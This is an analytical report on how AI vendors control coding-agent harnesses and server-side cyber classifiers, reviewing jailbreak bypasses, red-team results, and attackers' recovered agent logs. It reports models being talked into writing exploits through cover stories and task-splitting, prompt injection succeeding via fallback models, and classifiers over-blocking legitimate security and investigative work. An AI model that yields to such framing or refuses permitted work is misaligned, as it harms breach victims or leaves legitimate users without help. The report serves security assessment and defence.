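Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said in January that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said outside harnesses caused bugs that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. PiunikaWeb (2026) adds that these harnesses produced unusual traffic without the telemetry that Claude Code sends, which made it harder to debug problems, set rate limits and help customers. The traffic could also set off Anthropic's abuse filters.

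By April the emphasis had moved to capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Cherny as saying that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web put the cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices. The developer's blog post gives nearly the same range for a $200-a-month subscriber, but apparently per month, so the daily figure may be much too high. Even the monthly figure would make such a customer expensive to serve.

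One objection to the cutoff was that subscribers had the same usage limits whichever program they used. But The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) points out that flat fees assume average use. An agent that never stops can easily use the whole allowance, which a person at a keyboard rarely does.

Critics thought Anthropic wanted to keep customers inside its own products. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused it of copying his program's popular features and then shutting out open-source tools. He had joined OpenAI in February, which gave him an interest in the dispute and led some to suspect that Anthropic was retaliating. His move didn't start the dispute, though, because the first block came five weeks earlier. In *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users*, Tan called the bans a business model failure and criticised Google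 for similar ones. OpenAI, by contrast, worked with OpenCode so that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans there.

The commercial and technical explanations could both be true, since a company can have a real capacity problem and also prefer the solution that favours its own product. The June reversal fits a pricing dispute better than a safety measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests Anthropic feared losing customers to cheaper competitors shortly before its planned stock market listing. None of the reasons Shihipar and Cherny gave concerned malicious users, so an assessor shouldn't count the block as a safeguard against them.

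### Why a program can't easily prove what it is

Suppose a vendor did want to restrict its models to its own harness for safety reasons. Its server receives only messages. It can check that each message comes with a valid credential, which works fairly well because the account's owner has a reason to keep the credential private. Checking which program sent the message is harder. The vendor could build a secret into its harness and use it to sign every request, but the secret would then be on the user's own computer. The vendor needs to hide the secret from that same user, who can take the program apart or study what it sends.

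Keeping the source code private doesn't change this much, as the earlier history of Claude Code shows. A vendor can make imitation tedious by changing its client often and refusing outdated versions. On the day of the January block, PiunikaWeb reported, one developer had already released a patch that he expected to restore access for a while. The need for constant repairs may make ordinary customers give up and pay, but it is less of a problem for an attacker, who needs access only until a job is finished. Legal demands also work better against a public project with a known maintainer than against someone with a private copy.

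Even if Anthropic could identify its own client perfectly, a user could still control that client with another program. After the April restrictions, some subscribers ran OpenClaw through Claude Code. Anthropic would know that its client had sent the request, but not whether anyone was reading the approval prompts or whether the user had switched them off.

### What hardware attestation could add

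Hardware attestation is the strongest available answer to the problem of the hidden secret. It puts the secret in a chip that the computer's owner can't easily read. In outline:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives it a private signing key.
2. As the computer starts, it records a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software it loads, and a trusted part of the system does the same for the harness.
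3. The vendor's server sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

The random number stops someone from replaying an old answer. If a user removed the approval prompts from the harness, its fingerprint would change and the server could refuse the request. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity already do something similar on phones, where they help an app's developer check that requests come from a genuine copy of the app.

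This check would be harder to do on the computers where people use coding agents than on phones. Phone makers tightly control the operating system, whereas a PC's owner can usually install anything, including software that alters a program after the system has fingerprinted it. A vendor would therefore have to approve the operating system and much of what runs on it, as well as the harness. Researchers have also extracted keys from security chips, though this takes far more skill than editing a harness. The check also establishes only which software is running, so a malicious person could still type a harmful request into an approved copy.

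The check would seriously harm open tools. A vendor could approve an official release of OpenCode, but each user's changes would produce a new fingerprint and need a new approval. The licence would still let people edit the program, but the edited version would no longer work with that vendor's models. Rented servers and older machines might not be able to pass the check at all.

Researchers would have the same difficulty, because METR's time horizon tests, ExploitBench and the comparisons using mini-SWE-agent all run a vendor's model in a harness the vendor didn't write. A vendor could grant exemptions, but it would then choose who may test its models and with what tools.

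No major vendor is publicly known to require hardware attestation from coding agents. Anthropic's published rules rely on contract terms, which it reserves the right to enforce without notice. Requiring attestation on the paid API would undermine the product, since API customers write their own programs. If a vendor required it only for subscriptions, an attacker could use the API instead.

A narrower use of attestation seems more promising. A vendor could require customers with special access to send requests from registered machines, and use attestation to recognise those machines whatever harness they run. This would make stolen keys less useful, as do the registered network addresses that OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, and it would place almost no burden on open tools.

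### What traffic reveals without the client's identity

A vendor can learn a lot without knowing which program a customer uses, because any harness has to send the model the conversation and the results of earlier commands. The vendor also knows how much each account uses. Suppose someone connects a 100-line harness to a paid account and tells it to look for weaknesses in the servers of a dozen unrelated companies. The model's tool calls contain the scanning commands, and the results may name the companies. The vendor would see much the same thing if the person used Claude Code. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, covered in the next section, inspect this material.

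Without telemetry, the vendor may not learn whether a person approved an action, and a harness can be built to send back false results. Odd behaviour may reveal an imitation client, but it is weak evidence of the user's intent. In January, most people using an imitation of Claude Code probably wanted a cheaper way to write software, and an attacker could have been using the genuine client.

Identity checks help Anthropic establish who holds an account, whichever program that person runs. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves Anthropic's explanation that an outside company, Persona, collects an ID and a selfie.

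### Mistaken bans

When Anthropic tightened its checks in January, its abuse filters automatically banned some users who had broken its rule against outside harnesses. Shihipar acknowledged that the bans were a mistake, and by January 10 Anthropic had lifted all the ones it knew of. It didn't say how many accounts it had banned.

Two later cases are less clear. *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Steinberger's account on April 10 for "suspicious activity" and restored it within hours, after his post about it attracted attention. In August, Anthropic suspended Alex Getman, a developer who was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inside an unmodified copy of Claude Code. *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* (冬梅, 2026) gives a Chinese account of the argument that followed. Cherny said that Anthropic supports using other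 models in Claude Code and doesn't ban people for it. He thought a different account classifier was almost certainly responsible, and Anthropic restored the account. Getman had warned that he didn't know whether his set-up was the cause.

Both men could get the company's attention in public. Most users have to rely on the appeals process, for which Anthropic publishes totals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
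|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's figures cover bans for every reason, so they can't show how many involved outside harnesses. They also can't give the true error rate, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Many of the other accounts may have been fake, but some honest users probably gave up. Still, with 42,000 reversals in six months, Anthropic locked out a lot of people by mistake, even if it reversed some of the bans for other reasons.

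A mistaken ban usually hurts an honest user more than a correct one hurts a criminal group. The honest user may have only one account and depend on it for work, while the group expects to lose accounts and has others ready. This is a reason not to ban people on weak evidence such as an unfamiliar client. Anthropic can also warn users or slow their access, and by July it was charging subscribers per token when they used Pi. If it misidentified a customer's program under that arrangement, the customer would face an unexpected charge or a refused request but keep the account.

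## Safeguards on the vendor's server: Claude Fable 5

A vendor that can't tell which harness a customer is running can still inspect what the harness sends. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, as the most capable model it had offered to the public. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers screen all traffic and block most work that could help a cyberattack, whether it comes from Claude Code, OpenCode or a 100-line script.

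### One model under two names

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to Project Glasswing, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing exploits show how much difference the classifiers make. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to that model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the gap between their scores comes from controls on the server.

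Fallback, Anthropic's term for passing a blocked request to a weaker model, limits the help an attacker can get. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is still strong, and whether it helps the attacker depends on its own safeguards. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests without fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

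Anthropic has since updated the pair twice, with version 5.1 on September 1 and version 5.2 on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can still use Fable, while organisations still have to apply for Mythos.

### How the classifiers inspect a conversation

Anthropic describes two stages in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the second stage, a separate language model. The results from both stages determine whether the server blocks the conversation. Presumably the probe saves Anthropic the cost of running a second language model on every request.

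Anthropic trained the classifiers on a collection of harmful cyber exchanges, variations on these that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they allow abuse on a large scale. The training data should therefore include plenty of traffic that looks like an agent loop, with tool calls and command output.

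Suppose a programmer connects a home-made harness to Fable and asks the agent to fix the checkout page of a web shop. The probe does not escalate this request. Later in the session, the programmer asks the agent to break into a rival shop's customer database. The harness has to send that request to Anthropic too. The probe escalates it, the second classifier also labels it harmful, and the server blocks it. The activations exist only on the computers that run the model, so the programmer can't remove the probe by editing the harness.

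Many security skills are dual use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) | Block |
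| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Neither a classifier nor the model can check a user's claim to have permission, so Anthropic blocks the whole second category for the general public.

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the third category a safety margin. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the harmful ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a normally blocked request past the classifiers, but that request is likely to be one of the harmless ones in the margin.

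### What a home-made harness receives

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when the classifiers decline a request from a developer's own program, the server returns an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

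Anthropic's own apps generally switch to the weaker model automatically. A developer using the API has to request this, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended model for that category or by naming up to three from a permitted list. After a conversation switches, the server sends its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, as long as they include the fallback setting.

Other organisations' harnesses get the same responses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes an evaluation harness called Inspect. According to its June documentation, users could name fallback models for Fable 5, but Anthropic permitted only Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 and every fallback model refuse, Inspect returns the final refusal.

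| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Whether the classifiers inspect a request | Anthropic |
| Whether to block it | Anthropic |
| Whether to retry on a weaker model | The developer, when using the API |
| Which weaker models are available | Anthropic |
| What text the model and classifiers see | Mostly the developer |

A custom harness can still affect the outcome in the last row. It can leave out the purpose of a job, return false results or spread the work over several conversations. The server then applies the same checks to misleading information.

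A server-side safeguard can also be invisible to the harness. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, describes a safeguard against people using Fable to develop competing frontier models. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic planned to alter users' queries and steer the model without telling them. After heavy criticism, the company switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback. A hidden control gives an attacker less feedback, but honest users can't tell why their answers got worse or appeal a mistake.

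### Keeping the data

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time may miss an attack spread across many. At launch, Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It uses the data to find new jailbreaks and attacks that span several requests, and to reduce mistaken blocks. It said it would not train models on the data, would log all human access to it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

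Many businesses don't want a vendor to store their code or documents. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* adds that the monitoring runs on customers' own clouds. Part of a server-side safeguard therefore runs on computers that the customer rents, so an assessor should ask whether the customer could switch the monitoring off and whether Fable would keep working without it.

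### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes an order, issued on national security grounds, to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

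The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" in their negotiations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining few, Anthropic said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

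The suspension shows how much control a vendor has over a model on its own servers. Anthropic cut off every harness at once, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. But Anthropic couldn't limit the suspension to the customers covered by the order, because its account system couldn't separate them from everyone else.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable. A blocked request would normally have gone to Opus 4.8, so the bypass seems to have helped its users little.

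Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after it shared Amazon's report with her. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contains. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that models need to answer them for defence to keep up with attack. Someone else told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

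David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order, according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic says it moved quickly to address the jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic first saw nothing that needed fixing, then trained the new classifier once the order was in force. According to Axios, Anthropic did tell officials that the report showed no flaw in Fable's safety systems.

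There was also a reasonable argument for caution, regardless of how harmful Amazon's results were. Within days of the launch, outsiders had got past what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards. Officials couldn't yet know whether a related method would give access to the much more dangerous abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't publish its comparison with other models until June 30.

I find Anthropic's case about the outputs themselves more convincing, mainly because others can repeat its comparison with publicly available models. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. I would give this more weight if it came directly from the Center.

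Later policy also makes the bypass look less serious. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still refuses to write exploits or to search compiled programs for flaws, which is more useful to attackers who don't have the source. If Amazon's examples involved source code, most of what the researchers obtained in June is now permitted.

### A scale for jailbreaks

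The two sides had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks that the same technique works on.
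- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level (for example, when there is no quick fix) but can't lower it.

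Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of it are right.

The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. As freely available models improve, a given jailbreak scores lower even if an attacker could do just as much damage with it. This makes sense for deciding whether to suspend one model, since the attacker could use another, but it is less useful for judging the total danger to the public. Anthropic also drafted the scale just after a dispute that the first axis would settle in its favour, although Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is one of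 its partners.

Custom harnesses can affect the last two axes. A jailbreak that takes many retries is hard to weaponise by hand, but someone could build the retries into a program and publish it. The technique would then be easier to find and use, and its score should rise. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists custom harnesses, prompts and multi-agent pipelines among the ways to circumvent its safeguards, so a safeguard that worked only when the user ran Claude Code would not count as robust.

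### Attacks on Fable 5.1

In Anthropic's own test, an attacking model with no safety training tries to get Fable 5.1 to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files, stealing data or taking over a vulnerable server, inside a closed test environment. The attacker can call Fable up to 400 times in a session. It learns when the classifiers have blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. An automatic check determines whether each attack worked.

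This is close to a test of a hostile custom harness, since the attacker controls everything on the client side. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The test is good for comparing models, but it can't measure how often real attackers would succeed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it noted that most of the test's tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

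Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies Anthropic hired, had human testers try to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, but never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They also found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, because Fable had found and fixed the flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and had never shown Fable the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the classifiers blocked them. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but only with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical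 steps.

Those four exploits are the most important result for judging this safeguard, because they show what a classifier can miss when it receives only part of a job. How serious they are depends on how much Fable contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well by themselves. Checking this would require giving a weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, without Fable. The vulnerabilities in this test were public, so the weaker model's training data may already have included a lot about them. Fable's contribution might matter more against a new vulnerability.

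Two other companies found less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 files with known vulnerabilities. Fable identified the flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic permits, but it produced no working exploits. In chat, Gray Swan got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. With a sample of only 100, the true rate for similar harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%.

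Together these tests indicate that a novice or an ordinary programmer is unlikely to get Fable 5.1 to carry out a whole attack just by changing the harness. They are much weaker evidence about a state or a well-funded criminal group, because seventy-four hours is about two weeks of work for one person, and a state could assign a team for months. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, yet UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first look, so the testers' skill may matter more than the number of hours. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

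The tests also came before Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block fewer requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as those in 5.1. This is plausible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but results for 5.1 can't confirm it. A successful jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would also give an attacker more capability than one of 5.1. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark, and Mozilla reported that it did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws in Firefox.

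### A weakness in the fallback

Fallback can make an honest user's agent easier to hijack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) collects results from prompt injection tests that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. In one coding test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. Against a stronger attacker, Fable answered 2,826 requests without a failure, and every successful attack came through the fallback model.

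paddo, a developer, concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the product. The numbers exaggerate the difference between the models somewhat, because the classifiers pass on the most suspicious requests and leave Fable with the easier ones. But the concern is sound. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

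Anthropic could avoid this by refusing flagged requests outright, but every mistaken block would leave an honest user with no answer. A developer who cares more about preventing hijacking than avoiding interruptions can already choose outright refusals by leaving fallback off in the API.

### The cost in legitimate work

At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic has since changed them several times:

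| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1 | New cyber classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 makes about 60% fewer mistaken cyber blocks |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 makes about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 |

The August figure comes from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in which Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. If the two reductions in cyber blocks compound, these blocks interrupt Fable 5.2 users about a sixth as often as they interrupted Fable 5 users before September. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers only mistaken blocks, while the November figure covers all blocks.

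The safeguards also block some work unrelated to security. paddo points to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the cyber safeguards intervened, though each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Anthropic also notes that the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the effect on customers may be smaller.

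An average across all sessions also understates the effect on security workers, whose ordinary tasks are the ones the classifiers are designed to detect. paddo mentions a member of Anthropic's programme for vetted security workers who still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks. This is one anonymous comment, but it is consistent with Anthropic's billing. To discourage people from testing the limits at scale, Anthropic bills developers for some blocked requests, but only in categories where mistaken blocks are rare. In September it billed for biology but not for cyber.

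### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Blocking most security work for everyone would leave defenders with weaker tools than the model can provide, so Anthropic removes some of the blocks for people it has checked. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, introduced in October. Professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work, and each tier includes the company's most capable models, including Mythos. A separate programme covers the life sciences, and in September it was open only to US organisations, according to paddo.

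OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, covered earlier, serves much the same purpose. Both tie permission to the account, so a vetted customer can use it in any compatible harness and nobody else can get it by editing a harness. The remaining weakness is stolen access, which OpenAI's registered network addresses help to limit.

The companies differ more in how they treat ordinary customers. Anthropic judges each conversation as it happens and sends a flagged request to a weaker model. OpenAI also uses classifiers, but its published rules focus more on the account, and OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation.

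When Anthropic's system makes a mistake, the customer usually gets a weaker answer, whereas a mistake by OpenAI's could stop a company's work. But OpenAI's approach is better suited to catching an attacker who spreads a job over many harmless-looking requests, as Trajectory Labs did. Anthropic needs its retained data to catch the same pattern. OpenAI can reject individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't keep, which makes its system more like Anthropic's.

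Anthropic also gives businesses some of Mythos' ability without giving them the model. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, and any Claude Enterprise customer can use it, even outside the verification programme. The customer receives the findings but doesn't write the prompts. Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model, so a malicious customer has much less to modify, though they could still submit someone else's code.

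## Attackers' own agents found in 2026

The testers who attacked Fable 5.1 worked for companies that Anthropic had hired. Real attackers also left records in 2026, and security researchers recovered enough to see which harnesses attackers chose, whose access they used and how the safeguards responded. The most informative records come from an amateur who used ordinary coding agents, various people whose prompt logs ended up online, and the makers of an agent that runs on other people's models.

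### An amateur with a copied Claude Code

In June 2026, the owner of a hacked server found that the intruder was using it to attack other organisations. The owner downloaded the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine and shared it with OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions in the folder, along with tools and records from break-ins at at least 14 companies.

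The attacker used unmodified harnesses, doing almost everything through Claude Code and occasionally using Codex. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a developer who used it on a rented server to design websites. According to OALABS, someone broke into that server on February 2 and copied the whole installation to another machine two weeks later. The copy presumably included the developer's login, in which case Anthropic would have seen an account with months of harmless use. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the folder contained other stolen copies of Claude, so this was probably how the attacker usually got access.

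The attacker had little skill. Many of his instructions were as vague as "recon this". Claude found the exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location.

The attacker got past most refusals by presenting the work as authorised security testing. In all those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 raised nine policy violations and GPT-5.2-Codex raised one, which is very few for a campaign against 14 companies. These counts don't give a refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and a model can hesitate or decline without raising a formal violation.

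The same model, Opus 4.5, refused about 97% of malicious requests in Anthropic's test of Claude Code with its safety text. The attacker ran Claude Code unmodified, so his copy presumably included that text too. Most of the difference probably comes from his cover story, since the test's requests were openly malicious. An assessor who relied on the 97% figure would have badly overestimated the protection against him.

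Most of the blocks came when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. A legitimate tester has no reason to sell a client's records, so his cover story as a tester no longer fitted the request. By then he had already broken in, and he eventually got a list of options. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

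OALABS argues against making models refuse more. Its own analysts ran into several Claude policy violations while building a harmless program to read the attacker's logs. This is a strong objection to safeguards that depend on how a user describes a job, since here they hindered the investigators as well as the criminal. OALABS also thinks the attacker could have done the same work with a less restrictive model such as Kimi. Whether that is true depends on how capable the alternatives are, which the next section covers.

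Both models he used were at least a generation old. Fable 5's classifiers block exploit-writing whatever permission the user claims, so his cover story alone shouldn't work there, but he didn't need Fable 5. A vendor that puts its strictest controls on its newest model also has to consider what people can do with the older models it still sells.

### Talos' collection of prompt logs

Coding agents save a record of their prompts on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, collected such records from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed them online by accident, and that they mostly used closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August, goes through the operations one by one. These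 five show the range:

| Operation | Harness | Operator's skill | Effect of the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to knock websites offline | Stock | Little understanding of programming | The model resisted, but only after building the basic tool |
| Sending mass email to test old addresses | Stock | Good with email systems, weak at software | The model objected, then changed its mind after one unverified claim |
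| Collecting passwords and keys from vulnerable websites | Stock, with detailed standing instructions | Intermediate intruder, novice to intermediate developer | Unknown, because no conversation survived |
| Attacking Telegram apps and cryptocurrency wallets | OpenClaw, heavily customised | Able to configure an autonomous agent and build apps with it | The operator switched to an uncensored model |
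| Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins | Purpose-built | Able to build and run a system of many agents | Little or no resistance |

Talos found no sophisticated tricks: most operators got past refusals by claiming ownership or permission, and some split the work into harmless-looking parts.

The operator who collected passwords also shows how little an attacker needs to change in a stock harness. His settings file let the agent run 121 kinds of command without asking, including live tests of stolen credentials. Legitimate users of Claude Code write similar rules to avoid interruptions. His target list contained 9,180 internet addresses, and the recovered files appear to hold data from 54 of them.

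In the Telegram case, the first model's refusals delayed the operator, who spent a long time trying to persuade it before giving up. But OpenClaw works with many models, so he could replace the model and keep the agent's instructions, memory and methods. With an uncensored model, the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The switch may also have reduced the quality of the agent's work, but the refusals would have hindered him much more if his harness had worked with only one vendor's model.

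Refusals also hindered some novices looking for bugs to report for money. The model often requested proof of permission before testing a company's systems, and in one case it would run only checks that didn't change anything. At other times it went ahead once the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. Talos describes similar inconsistency in the logs of a Brazilian operator. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it helped him guess passwords.

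Talos concludes that what operators get from AI depends largely on the skill they already have. The Brazilian's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. A Chinese-speaking operator's agent took more than 4,200 actions in two very long sessions and found a way to watch private camera recordings, but failed to take over the server. Hephaestus, by contrast, ran several campaigns over a period of months and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

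The amateur in the OALABS case broke into 14 companies with hardly any skill, which seems to contradict this, but he apparently couldn't turn the access into money, and he gave investigators his name. Talos' novices had similar trouble. They got tools that technically worked, but they couldn't fix or improve them. Breaking in may now take much less skill than profiting from it, though victims have their data stolen either way.

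### An agent that runs on other people's models

Symantec, a security company, found the third example with a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that researchers can study them. The decoy looked like an AI service left open to the internet. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's program connected to it and sent its complete instructions, apparently for a working model to carry out. Symantec published its findings in October.

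*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a purpose-built harness. Its request to the model defined about 74 tools, including tools for scanning the internet, exploiting common website software, copying databases and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The model's instructions were to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The agent was also meant to install programs that mine cryptocurrency on the computers it took over.

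The attackers planned to avoid paying for a model by having their agent look for ones that other people have left open, including private model servers, hastily built test systems, and gateways (programs that pass a company's requests to its paid accounts with AI vendors). Many of these accept requests in the same format, so a single scanner can find them and the agent can use whichever one responds. This practice, called LLMjacking, leaves the owner to pay for the computing power or tokens.

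The operators' skill is harder to judge. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that none of the techniques were new, but Symantec thought combining them in one agent would let less skilled people run a broad campaign. Whoever assembled the agent was probably at least a competent programmer, but they carelessly sent their whole design to a decoy.

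The instructions contained text meant to override a commercial model's refusals, but nobody knows whether it would have worked. The captured request never reached any vendor's safeguards. Symantec's decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, so the discovery shows what the agent was designed to do, not how many systems it had broken into.

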